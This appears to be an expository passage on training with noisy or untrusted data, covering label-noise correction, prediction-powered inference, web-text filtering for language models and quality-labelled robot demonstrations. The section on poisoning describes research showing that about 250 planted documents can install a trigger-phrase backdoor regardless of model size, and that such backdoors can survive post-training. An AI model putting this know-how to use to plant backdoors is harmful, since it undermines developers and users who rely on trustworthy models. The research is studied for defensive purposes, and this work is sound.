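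Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, estimate this matrix from a small trusted set. Their Gold Loss Correction has three steps:

1. Train a network on the unreliable labels. Its output for an image is a set of probabilities for the label that the image would get, errors included.
2. Run this network on the trusted images of each class i and average its output probabilities. The average is the estimate of row i of C.
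3. Train a new network on everything. On trusted images, compare its output with the label as usual. On the others, first multiply its output by the transpose of C, which turns a prediction of the true class into a prediction of the unreliable label.

In the cat example, a new network that gives an image a 100% probability of being a cat would predict the label "cat" with probability 40% and "dog" with probability 60%. A "dog" label is therefore only weak evidence against a cat, while a "cat" label rules out a dog.

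It matters that step 2 averages the probabilities instead of counting the network's top guesses. If only 30% of cats carried the wrong label, the network's top guess for every cat might still be "cat", and counting would find no errors. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the counting version, which came second overall, with an average error of 14.2% on the CIFAR-10 images against 6.9% for the full method.

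They corrupted the labels of several image and text datasets with noise at eleven strengths from 0 to 1. Uniform noise of strength s replaces a share s of the labels with random ones. Flip noise relabels a share s of each class as one other class. A third type replaces labels at random, but only within groups of similar classes. The table gives the test error averaged over all strengths, with 5% of the training data trusted. The uncorrected learner uses all the labels as they are. The "Forward" method of Patrini and colleagues also corrects the loss with a matrix, but estimates it without trusted labels.

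| Dataset and noise | Trusted data only | Uncorrected | Forward | Gold Loss Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), uniform | 39.6% | 31.9% | 9.1% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10, flips | 39.6% | 53.3% | 38.6% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), uniform | 82.4% | 48.8% | 47.7% | 42.4% |
| CIFAR-100, flips | 82.4% | 62.1% | 61.6% | 27.1% |
| CIFAR-100, similar classes | 82.4% | 50.9% | 51.0% | 34.8% |
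| Film reviews (2 classes), flips | 45.4% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 24.9% |

On CIFAR-10, training on the 2,500 trusted images together with the corrected labels gave a lower error than training on 12,500 trusted images alone, which gave 17.4%. Adding the corrected labels therefore helped more than adding 10,000 trusted images would have.

The trusted set made almost no difference for uniform noise on CIFAR-10. Forward treats the images that the network most confidently assigns to a class as true members of that class, which works as long as the correct label is the most common one. Once more than half of the cats are labeled "dog", the unreliable data alone doesn't indicate which label is correct, but a few trusted images of cats do.

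The gain was smaller with more natural errors. Hendrycks and colleagues also took labels from a poorly trained network that was right on only 40% of CIFAR-10 images. With 1% of the data trusted, the correction reduced the error from 28.3% to 26.9%. With 5% trusted, the error fell from 27.1% to 21.9%. The correction can also increase the error when there are very few trusted samples. On pictures of house numbers with uniform label noise and 1% trusted data, the average error was 28.1% with the correction and 25.5% without it.

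The method also assumes that errors depend only on the true class. If blurry photos of cats are mislabeled "dog" more often than sharp ones, a single matrix can only give the average error rate for cats. Errors probably vary in this way on Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing pictures with labels taken from online marketplaces. The correction reached 80.7% accuracy on that dataset, compared with 79.0% for Forward, a much smaller gap than on artificially flipped labels.

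A recent relative of the method deals with language models as judges of other models' answers. Suppose a judge approves 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If it approves a share q of all answers, the share of good ones is

(q − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3),

so an approval rate of 60% means that half the answers are good. When both error rates equal ρ, the denominator is the familiar 1−2ρ. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the two approval rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate. It also has a version in which the rates can differ between regions of the output space, which relaxes the assumption of a single matrix. Most existing pipelines, according to the same paper, either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or patch them with heuristics.

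### Prediction-powered inference

A learner who only needs an average, such as the mean score of a large pile of essays, can do without any model of the errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine N cheap labels Ŷ from a machine-learning model with n trusted samples that have both a cheap label and a true one, Y:

estimate = (average of the N cheap labels) + (average of Y − Ŷ over the n trusted samples).

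If the model scores essays half a point too high on average, the second term estimates this error from the trusted samples and subtracts it. The final estimate is therefore unbiased no matter how bad the model is, as long as the trusted samples are a random draw from the same population.

Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that survey statisticians have used this formula since the 1970s. Angelopoulos and colleagues had already acknowledged this for the mean. Their contribution was to extend the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, with an arbitrary black-box model supplying the predicted labels.

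If the trusted and cheap samples are separate, the variance of the estimate is

Var(Y − Ŷ)/n + Var(Ŷ)/N.

Suppose Y has variance 1 and the unreliable labels Ŷ explain 75% of it, so that Y − Ŷ has variance 0.25 and Ŷ has variance 0.75. With 1,000 trusted samples and 100,000 unreliable labels, the estimate has variance 0.25/1,000 + 0.75/100,000 = 0.0002575. Matching this with trusted labels alone would take about 3,880 samples.

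*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) lets the unreliable labels count for less by multiplying every Ŷ in the formula by a weight λ, estimated from the data. With λ = 0 the learner uses only the trusted labels, and λ = 1 gives the original method. This table gives the effective sample size of 1,000 trusted labels in the 75% example, assuming the learner knows the best λ.

| Number of cheap labels | λ = 1 | Best λ |
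|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| 10,000 | 3,080 | 3,140 |
| 100,000 | 3,880 | 3,880 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,990 | 3,990 |

The limit is 4,000. In general, if r is the correlation between the unreliable labels and the true ones, even unlimited unreliable labels multiply the effective size of the trusted set by at most 1/(1−r²). A factor of four requires a correlation of 0.87, and a correlation of 0.5 gives only 1.33. Once that limit is reached, halving the error requires four times as many trusted labels.

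Assuming nothing about the errors greatly limits how much the unreliable labels can help. If two classes are equally common and 30% of labels are flipped at random, the labels have a correlation of 0.4 with the truth. With prediction-powered inference, they can make 1,000 trusted labels as useful as at most 1,190. A learner who correctly assumed that exactly 30% of the labels in each class were wrong could get the equivalent of 160,000 clean labels from a million unreliable ones, but would be badly wrong if that assumption failed.

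*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies the method to evaluation, where human judgements are expensive. A natural way to judge an automatic metric is by how many trusted labels it saves, which depends on its correlation with human ratings. A constant bias in the metric does no harm because the trusted samples remove it.

### When the cheap labels cost accuracy

With λ = 1, bad labels from the unreliable dataset make the estimate worse. If they are pure noise with the same variance as Y, they double the estimate's variance, so 1,000 trusted labels give only the precision that 500 would give alone. The *PPI++* paper claims that its intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data".

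Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this holds only in large samples. The learner has to estimate λ from the same few trusted labels, and the error in λ adds variance. For normal data with unlimited cheap labels, the tuned method beats the trusted labels alone only if

|r| > 1/√(n−2).

The correlation must exceed 0.24 with 20 trusted labels and 0.1 with 102. If the learner estimates λ on one half of the trusted data and applies it to the other half, these thresholds rise to 0.35 and 0.14.

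Still, a learner with a few hundred trusted labels risks very little by also using the unreliable ones. By Mani and colleagues' formulas, if the unreliable labels are completely useless, using them raises the variance by 5% at 20 trusted labels (11% with the split) and by about 0.1% at 1,000 (about 0.2% with the split).

Confidence intervals are a bigger worry in small samples. Without the split, the usual formula always gives a smaller variance than it would for trusted labels alone, even when the true variance is larger. Mani and colleagues tested this on protein data, using AlphaFold predictions that had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth. With 20 trusted labels, the unsplit method's intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the split method or from trusted labels alone.

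The intervals fail much more badly if the model was trained on the same trusted samples that are later used to correct it. The model's errors on those samples are unusually small, so the learner underestimates both the correction and the uncertainty. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* with house prices at 46,418 locations. They estimated how prices vary with income, night-time light and road length, using 1,000 trusted prices for the estimate and another 1,000 to train the model. These are the results for income.

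| Method | How often 90% intervals contain the truth | Interval width, relative to trusted labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels alone | 89% | 1.00 |
| Tuned method, separate training data | 89% | 0.92 |
| Tuned method, model also trained on the trusted labels | 51% | 0.32 |

The invalid intervals make it look as if the unreliable labels had multiplied the data tenfold. Their real benefit was equivalent to having about 18% more trusted labels, far less than the factor of four in the worked example.

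A learner with no separate training data can divide the trusted set into parts and label each part with a model trained on the others. The intervals remain valid, but Song and colleagues found that they were sometimes wider than those from trusted labels alone, because the models were poor. The intervals became the narrower of the two once the researchers added a simulated predictor strongly related to price.

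### Trusted sets that do not represent the target

All these guarantees assume that the model's average error is the same on the trusted samples as on the rest. Suppose a model scores short essays 0.5 points too high and long ones 1.0 point too high, half of the essays are long, and the graders checked only short ones. The correction subtracts 0.5 when it should subtract 0.75, so the final estimate is 0.25 too high. Having graders check more short essays, or the model score more essays, would not reduce this bias.

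Weighting each trusted error by the inverse of the essay's chance of being checked solves the problem if we know how that chance depends on length, and if some long essays were checked. Song and colleagues review several recent extensions that work this way, some of which estimate the chances from the data.

No such repair works when an example's chance of being in the trusted set depends on its true outcome. Song and colleagues simulated this by making expensive houses 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to have a trusted price. Every method they tried was biased, including the analysis of trusted prices alone, and the bias generally grew as the selection got stronger. They warn that the learner can't detect such selection from the data, because a test would need the missing prices. The learner therefore has to rely on knowledge of how the trusted set was collected.

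Even when a trusted set represents the whole population well, using it to correct a model's errors can leave a biased estimate of the difference between groups. Mozer considers an experiment in which a language model scores essays from a treated group and a control group, and the researcher computes one correction from all the trusted essays. The same correction applies to both groups, so it cancels when the researcher subtracts their averages. If the model scores treated essays 0.3 points too high and control essays 0.1 too high, a treatment with no effect appears to add 0.2 points. More trusted labels don't remove this bias. Separate corrections for the two groups do, but each uses only part of the trusted set.

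This mistake is easy to make with language models. A treatment that teaches students to write longer or more polished essays may well change how a model scores them without changing their quality.

Mozer also recommends using rules from the survey literature to decide which samples to check. Suppose half the essays are short, with model errors that have a standard deviation of 0.2, and half are long, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The best plan uses four fifths of the trusted labels on the long essays and corrects each half separately. An even split would need 36% more trusted labels to reach the same precision. To get this gain, the researcher needs a rough idea of the two error sizes in advance.

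### When most of the data are corrupted

Prediction-powered inference gains nothing from labels that are unrelated to the truth, and the robust estimators in earlier sections fail once most samples are corrupted. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies what a learner can still do when only a fraction α of the samples is clean and the rest may be anything.

If half the data are clean (α = 1/2), an adversary can copy the clean distribution and shift the copy far away. The data then contain two identical clusters, and no method can identify the real one. But the learner can report both. Charikar and colleagues call a problem list-decodable if an efficient algorithm can return a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate. When α is 10%, the adversary can build nine false clusters, so the list needs room for at least ten answers. The list's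 length depends on α and doesn't have to grow with the number of dimensions.

As with the spectral filter, corrupted samples can shift an answer far only if they look different from the clean ones, and that difference lets the algorithm split them into separate clusters. It solves an optimisation problem whose minimum would be low if all the data were clean. When the minimum is too high, it finds and removes the samples responsible.

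For a mean in many dimensions, suppose the clean samples have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best candidate on the list then has an error of order

σ/√α.

With α = 10% this is about 3.2σ.

A learner can use a few trusted samples to pick the right candidate, an approach that Charikar and colleagues call semi-verified learning. Suppose the right candidate is 3.2σ from the true mean and a false one is 20σ from the right one. Measured along the line between the two candidates, a trusted sample must be at least 6.8σ from the true mean to land closer to the false one. This happens at most about 2% of the time for any distribution with this variance. Each further sample makes a wrong choice much less likely, so about log m trusted samples are enough to choose among m candidates. If two candidates are close together, picking the wrong one adds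 little error.

The benefit depends on the number of dimensions. By the √(d/n) rule for the mean of clean samples, averaging ten trusted samples in 1,000 dimensions gives an error of about 10σ. Using the same ten samples to choose from the list reduces this to about 3.2σ, ignoring constants. Averaging alone would take about 100 trusted samples to reach the same accuracy. In one dimension the list doesn't help, because a single trusted sample already has an error of about σ.

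Most of the clean data still go to waste. A million samples with α = 10% include 100,000 clean ones, and a learner who could identify them would have an error of 0.1σ in 1,000 dimensions. About 100 clean samples would be enough to match the guaranteed error of 3.2σ, so the learner gets the benefit of roughly one clean sample in a thousand. Charikar and colleagues mention buyers who must choose between a small trusted dataset and a large unreliable one for the same money. By this guarantee, the unreliable dataset replaces about αd trusted samples, and making it larger does not raise that number.

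## Low-quality web text in language-model training

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in trillions of tokens of text. Most of this text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Much of the archive is low-quality text, such as menus, advertisements and garbled tables, but little of it is meant to mislead. Developers usually discard most of the archive before training. This saves a lot of computation in small training runs but seems to become wasteful as models grow. Deliberately poisoned documents are a separate problem, because a few hundred can be enough to do harm.

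### How filters choose text

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied standard filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. A filter that keeps only English text left 28% of the sample, and one that removes pages with many repeated lines or phrases left 45%. RefinedWeb, a pipeline that combines these rules with similar ones, left 13%. The recipe for DCLM-Baseline, a widely used open dataset, also removes duplicates and pages with low quality scores, and it left 2.1%.

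The quality scores usually come from fastText, a small classifier that looks at which words a page contains. For DCLM-Baseline, the classifier learned to distinguish ordinary web pages from two collections of good examples, one of simple explanations on the forum Reddit and one of instructions with answers, so its scores measure how closely a page resembles those examples.

Filters based on different examples of good text select different pages. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares this classifier with two filters that favour pages similar to benchmark questions. Each filter kept its top 10% of the text, but only 19% of those selections were common to all three. Two of the filters shared only 32% of their selections but produced models with nearly identical scores, so each must have discarded a lot of text as useful as what it kept.

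The scores are informative. In *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models on slices of DCLM-Baseline with different quality scores. Results on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, varied by 8 percentage points between slices. But on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday reasoning, text with higher scores sometimes gave worse results.

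With a moderate amount of computation, filtering is well worth the loss of text. The best filter in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* matched the results of unfiltered text with about a fifth of the computation, on the benchmarks it was designed for. It reduced computation tenfold for ARC-Easy, which tests grade-school science, but less than twofold for WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Useful science text is probably concentrated in certain pages, while almost any text contains pronouns.

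### Less variety, more repetition

A strict filter can leave too little text. A common rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion tokens. The filtered web dataset DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion, so training would go through it more than five times. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC, another large web dataset, has 630 billion tokens. A training run of 15 trillion tokens, a typical length for production models, would go through it about 24 times.

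Each time a text is repeated, the model learns less from it, and eventually the model memorises the text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. Researchers disagree about when repetition becomes a serious problem. *MiniMax-01* (2025), the technical report on a production model, found that low-quality text loses much of its value after two passes, while high-quality text remains useful for about four. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found that, with a suitably adjusted training recipe, up to ten passes over a strictly filtered dataset could beat one pass over a dataset ten times as large.

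*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports the opposite ranking. In its experiments, a single pass over unfiltered text beat repeated passes over strictly filtered text, though a moderate filter with some repetition would probably have beaten both. Repetition did more harm to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, than to ordinary dense models. Many of the largest models have a mixture-of-experts design, so results from dense models may understate the harm from repetition.

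These results can all be right, because the number of repetitions depends on the training budget as well as the filter. A small budget may need only one pass over the best text. As the budget grows, the developer must either repeat that text or add lower-quality text.

### The best filter depends on compute

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) argued early on that the right choice of training data depends on the training budget, with evidence from models that match images to captions. In its example, a developer with enough compute for six passes over one pool of data could make six passes over the best pool or two passes over each of the best three. The best pool improves the model more at first but becomes less useful with repetition.

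*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found the same trend in language models, even without repetition. The researchers kept the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of Nemotron-CC and measured training compute in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations. Keeping 3% was best below 10²¹ FLOPs, 10% was best around 10²², and their fitted curves favour 30% from about 10²³. The best percentage to keep roughly follows

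F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25,

where C is the training compute. Doubling the share of text kept therefore goes with a 16-fold increase in compute.

Every model in this comparison saw its text only once, so repetition cannot explain the trend. Training a model of fixed size for longer changed the best filter much less than increasing model size did, which suggests that model size matters most. Larger models seem able to learn from text that is too noisy for smaller ones.

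The formula cannot hold indefinitely, because the share of text to keep reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, the size Mohri and colleagues give for the largest training runs, the formula gives 189%. It also describes a dataset whose makers had already removed duplicates and the worst pages and added rewritten text, so even the full dataset is much cleaner than Common Crawl.

Mohri and colleagues trained models of different sizes on their sample of the raw archive and on five filtered versions of it, repeating the text as often as needed. They measured how well each model predicted text from three cleaner datasets. With 15 million parameters, the model trained on unfiltered text seemed unlikely ever to overtake those trained on the four larger filtered versions. With 330 million or more, it eventually overtook all five.

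The unfiltered text needed much more training to overtake RefinedWeb as the sample grew. For a model with a billion parameters, it took about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion, so a 15-fold larger sample needed about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes.

Mohri and colleagues estimate from these crossing points that training on the full archive of 240 trillion tokens would beat training on RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ FLOPs, roughly 2,000 times the compute of the largest training runs. Two ways of fitting the curve gave similar answers, but both extrapolate from samples at most 1/24,000 the size of the archive. The comparison also covers only RefinedWeb, not stricter filters. The experiments give good reason to loosen filters as models grow, but they don't justify dropping filters at current levels of compute.

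### Why large models tolerate junk

Mohri and colleagues also added text meant to be useless to their sample, either random strings of letters or real web pages with the words shuffled. Both kinds made the smallest models worse, but the harm shrank as model size grew. At 330 million parameters and with enough training, adding up to several times as much shuffled text as real text improved the results. Shuffled text still carries some information, since a shuffled page about France still contains "France" and "Paris" together.

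They suggest that a large enough model handles junk with parts of the network that don't interfere with the rest. Their simplest example is a linear model learning k tasks with clearly different inputs. If the model has room for k separate patterns, it can learn every task perfectly, and a junk task does no harm. If it has less room, the junk competes with the useful tasks for space. The model separates the junk by its appearance, much as it could if each page carried a tag with its source.

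This doesn't work for false statements in normal prose. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained often enough on "The capital of France is Copenhagen" will learn it. To check how common such text is, they searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and used a language model to classify the pages. On average, between 2.0 and 5.9 pages per question supported the right answer, and at most 0.23 contradicted it.

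Their copy of the archive ends in 2022, so it contains little AI-generated text. They also tested only dense models and didn't study whether the advantage of unfiltered text persists through later training stages.

### Scheduling the good text

A developer who keeps the weaker text can still decide when the model trains on it. Many developers train first on broad web text and then, in a stage called midtraining, on a smaller curated dataset. In *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model to work out when to use the high-quality text and how to adjust the training settings accordingly.

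In the model, good and weak samples have the same correct answer but different noise variances, σ²_good and σ²_bad. As with the cheap thermometer, weak samples are right on average, so the model doesn't cover text that is systematically false. Each training step averages b samples, the batch size, and adjusts the parameters. After training for a time T, the excess error is roughly

T^(−s) + η ∫₀ᵀ K(T−t) · σ²(t)/b(t) dt, with K(u) = (u+1)^(−(2−1/β)),

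where η is the learning rate, σ²(t) is the average noise variance of the samples used at time t, and s and β describe how hard the problem is. The left-hand term is what the model hasn't learned yet. It shrinks with more steps. The integral adds up the noise from each step, and K gives less weight to early noise because later steps correct it. With β = 2, noise from 99 time units before the end counts a thousandth as much as noise from the last step.

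To find the best time for the good text, suppose that one good sample replaces a weak one at time t. The variance of the batch average falls by (σ²_bad − σ²_good)/b(t)², so the reduction in the final error is proportional to

K(T−t) / b(t)².

The good samples should go wherever this ratio is largest. If the batch size is constant, the ratio is largest at the end of training, when no later steps remain to correct the noise.

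But developers usually lower the learning rate near the end of training, which has much the same effect as a larger batch. The lower rate suppresses noise, so using clean text then prevents less noise, and the model also learns less from each sample. If b(t)² grows in proportion to K(T−t), the timing of the clean text makes no difference.

Zhu and colleagues then choose the batch size and the timing of the good text together. If noise is the main obstacle, the timing still doesn't matter, but batches of good text should be σ²_good/σ²_bad times the size of batches of weak text. If good text has a quarter of the noise variance, a batch a quarter as large gives an equally noisy step, so the same amount of text provides four times as many steps. If the model mainly needs more steps, the weak text should come first and the good text last, and the batch should stay as small as the hardware allows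 until near the end of the run, when it grows.

For real language models, a schedule called Drop-Stable-Rampup combines these ideas. The batch size drops when the curated text begins, stays low for a while and then rises. The table compares average benchmark scores for this schedule and two common ones that keep the batch size fixed. Cosine decay lowers the learning rate gradually, and warmup-stable-decay holds it steady before lowering it.

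| Model and curated text | Cosine decay | Warmup-stable-decay | Drop-Stable-Rampup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 billion parameters, 108 billion private tokens | 48.5 | 49.8 | 51.5 |
| 600 million parameters, 30 billion public tokens | 14.2 | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| 15 billion parameters, 30 billion public tokens | 20.9 | 23.4 | 28.7 |

A further test supports the explanation. On ordinary web text, dropping the batch size and then raising it scored 33.2, slightly below the 33.8 from raising it steadily. On curated text, dropping it first scored 49.1, compared with 47.7 for the steady increase. Keeping the batch small throughout gave the model the most steps but scored only 46.9 on curated text. The schedule with the drop takes 10–20% longer to run because small batches use the hardware less efficiently.

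None of these language-model runs varied when the good text was used. Zhu and colleagues did so only in simulations of their mathematical model. Luo and colleagues provide some direct evidence from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its average score rose from 50.6 to 51.0 when they ordered the text from worst to best, but they also changed the learning rate and averaged several late versions of the model. The 0.4-point gain is therefore weak evidence for any one of the three changes.

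### Repeating only the best text

Luo and colleagues also used selective repetition to train Kaiyuan-2B, an open model with two billion parameters. The second of five training phases used all of FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages, and the next three used its top 50%, 30% and 10%. The model was trained on the best tenth of the pages four times, the next fifth three times, the fifth after that twice, and the bottom half once. The best tenth made up 21% of the FineWeb-Edu text used in training, but the bottom half still made up 26%.

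This is a form of downweighting, since weak pages count for less but are not removed. The limit of four passes also keeps repetition within the range that is safe according to most of the studies above.

Luo and colleagues tested repetition by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens in each of four ways. MMLU is a broad exam of factual knowledge, and ARC-Challenge is a harder set of science questions.

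| Share of text kept | Approximate passes | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 30.8 | 42.1 | 50.6 |
| 77.4% | 1.3 | 31.7 | 38.5 | 50.5 |
| 33.4% | 3 | 32.4 | 41.1 | 50.8 |
| 13.8% | 7 | 33.0 | 35.8 | 48.9 |

They conclude that three passes over the best third work better than one pass over everything. But the difference is only 0.3 points and could easily be due to chance, since the version between the two scored lower than both. The drawback of the strictest filter is clearer. It gave the best score on MMLU but lost six points on ARC-Challenge.

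The experiment also tests a harsher method than the one used to train Kaiyuan-2B, because it discards the weaker text completely. Luo and colleagues didn't train a second Kaiyuan-2B without repetition for comparison. Kaiyuan-2B averaged 46.1 on benchmarks of Chinese, mathematics and programming, compared with 30.6 for SmolLM2, an open model of similar size. But Luo and colleagues had deliberately included a lot of text on those subjects in Kaiyuan-2B's training data, so repetition may explain little of the difference.

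### Rewriting weak text

Another option is to have a language model rewrite weak pages before training. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used a model with one billion parameters to turn web pages into step-by-step tutorials. They then trained a new model with 1.2 billion parameters on each data mixture, using the same model design, training settings and budget of 21 billion tokens for every run.

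An automatic classifier had rated each page's educational value from 0 to 5. Pages rated 4 or 5 counted as high-quality, and those rated 0 or 1 as low-quality. The scores below are macro-averages over 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reading, reasoning, language understanding, mathematics and tables, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Low-quality pages | 8.83 |
| Half low-quality pages, half rewritten low-quality pages | 9.63 |
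| High-quality pages | 11.82 |
| Half high-quality pages, half rewritten low-quality pages | 12.99 |
| Half high-quality pages, half rewritten high-quality pages | 14.30 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 13.77 |
| Half DCLM-Baseline, half rewritten low-quality pages | 12.62 |

Replacing half of the high-quality pages with rewritten low-quality ones raised the score by 1.17 points. Runs with different random seeds typically varied by less than half a point, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Niklaus and colleagues conclude that rewriting turns noisy web text into useful training data.

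The gain depends on what the rewritten text replaces. Training on DCLM-Baseline alone gave a higher score than training on the high-quality pages alone, and replacing half of DCLM-Baseline with the same kind of rewritten text lowered the score by 1.15 points. A developer with enough text of DCLM-Baseline's quality would have lost accuracy by doing this.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the low-quality pages themselves. Rewriting high-quality pages in the same way raised the score by 2.48 points, so the tutorial format seems to help whatever the source. The rewriting model may also add knowledge from its own training. Niklaus and colleagues don't report results for a mixture of high-quality pages and unrewritten low-quality pages, which would show how much the rewriting contributes.

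Rewriting can also reduce variety. A model trained only on tutorials made from high-quality pages scored 12.32, two points below one trained on an equal mixture of tutorials and original pages. In a comparison of rewriting models on mathematics problems, Qwen 3 followed the instructions perfectly, but 7,619 of 10,000 outputs began with the same word. SmolLM2 was much less consistent and often left solutions incomplete, but models trained on its more varied output scored higher.

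*LM-mixup* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions. It merges several weak examples on the same topic into one good one. Training on about 10,000 examples, some merged and some originally good, matched or beat training on the full set of 300,000.

Scheduling and repetition take less compute than rewriting because they leave the text unchanged. Niklaus and colleagues needed about 14,700 GPU hours to produce a dataset of 486 billion tokens by rewriting. Rewriting is probably worthwhile when good text is scarce, but the DCLM-Baseline result suggests first checking whether a better filter would be enough.

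### The number of poisoned documents

An attacker who publishes web pages can try to plant a specific behaviour in future models. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally until a particular trigger phrase appears. Random junk doesn't plant a specific behaviour, so a model's tolerance of junk is weak evidence that it would resist such an attack.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be a huge amount of text for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that share. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

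The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and each was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The two smaller sizes were also trained on half and twice as much text. Each of these eight settings was run with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each amount, which makes 72 models. The planted behaviour was harmless in itself, since the trigger only made the model produce gibberish.

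The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the attack. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments with a different planted behaviour and during fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected the attack.

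In most of the problems covered so far, a contamination fraction this small would be negligible. It could shift a median by only 0.000002σ. It probably matters more here because a rare trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in clean text, so clean samples don't counteract the corrupted ones as they normally would. Among the documents that contain the phrase, the contamination fraction is close to 100%, and adding clean documents without it doesn't change that. Souly and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that larger models learn from fewer examples.

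The result is limited because the largest model was small by current standards, the planted behaviours were simple, and further training on clean text slowly weakened one of them. Souly and colleagues also left open whether such backdoors survive post-training, the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

### Later work on poisoning

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor planted in pretraining can survive clean post-training, and does so more often in larger models.

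*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies attempts to change a model's general preferences without a trigger. The effect grows with the share of poisoned text, and larger models retain less of the effect after fine-tuning. This may be because ordinary text also discusses the things being compared, so clean documents can counteract the poisoned ones.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, study how much a model's general ability to predict clean text suffers when part of its training text is poisoned. In their experiments the harm follows a power law, Cε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and a is not a whole number. They prove that in a smooth problem the harm should generally grow like ε², because the poison shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and near the optimum the loss rises with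 the square of a small shift.

They explain the other exponents with a tradeoff between clean and corrupted extremes. Suppose the clean data have heavy tails, with a probability of about u^(−q) of exceeding u, and the learner limits every value to a cutoff τ. Clipping the clean tail causes an error of about τ^(−(q−1)), while the poison can add about ετ. The two are equal when τ = ε^(−1/q), and squaring the resulting error gives a loss of order

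ε^(2−2/q).

With q = 3, the exponent is 1.33. If the number of samples grows only as fast as the number of parameters, the exponent in Halder and colleagues' model falls to q/(q+2), or 0.6, and small amounts of poison do much more harm. They suggest that the limited length of training acts as the cutoff in a real language model, but this is still a hypothesis.

Ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, since the models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned on poisoned data scored about as well as unpoisoned ones. Adding more clean text doesn't dilute the poison. A screen that catches 90% of the poisoned documents would still help, because an attacker would need to plant about ten times as many. Developers who loosen their quality filters to use low-quality text therefore have a reason to screen for poison separately.

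## Robot demonstrations labelled by quality

Robots learn many skills by imitating recordings of people who steer them by remote control. Some of these demonstrations are slow or clumsy. A developer can discard those, or keep all the demonstrations and label each one by quality. The model then learns how actions differ with quality, and the user requests high quality when running the robot. Labelling can preserve much of the information that discarding would lose, but it depends on accurate labels.

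### Careful and careless actions in one model

Behaviour cloning, the standard form of imitation, trains a model to predict the demonstrator's action a from an observation o, usually camera images and joint positions. The model learns p(a | o), the probability of each action given the observation.

Suppose a dataset has 100 demonstrations of picking up a wine glass, 30 good and 70 poor. Just before contact, the gripper moves slowly in 90% of the good ones and 20% of the poor ones. The camera image is the same in both cases, so the model learns

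p(slow | o) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41.

If slow demonstrations approach at 5 cm/s and fast ones at 25 cm/s, a model that predicts the average action approaches at about 17 cm/s, a speed nobody demonstrated. Most recent robot models sample from the learned distribution instead, so they reproduce the mixture and move slowly 41% of the time. If a task has five moments that require slow movement and the model chooses independently at each, it gets all five right in 1.2% of attempts. More demonstrations in the same proportions would not change this.

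When demonstrations have a quality label q, the model learns p(a | o, q), the probability of action a given observation o and label q. When the user requests good quality, the gripper moves slowly with probability 0.9 at each of five moments and gets all five right in 59% of attempts.

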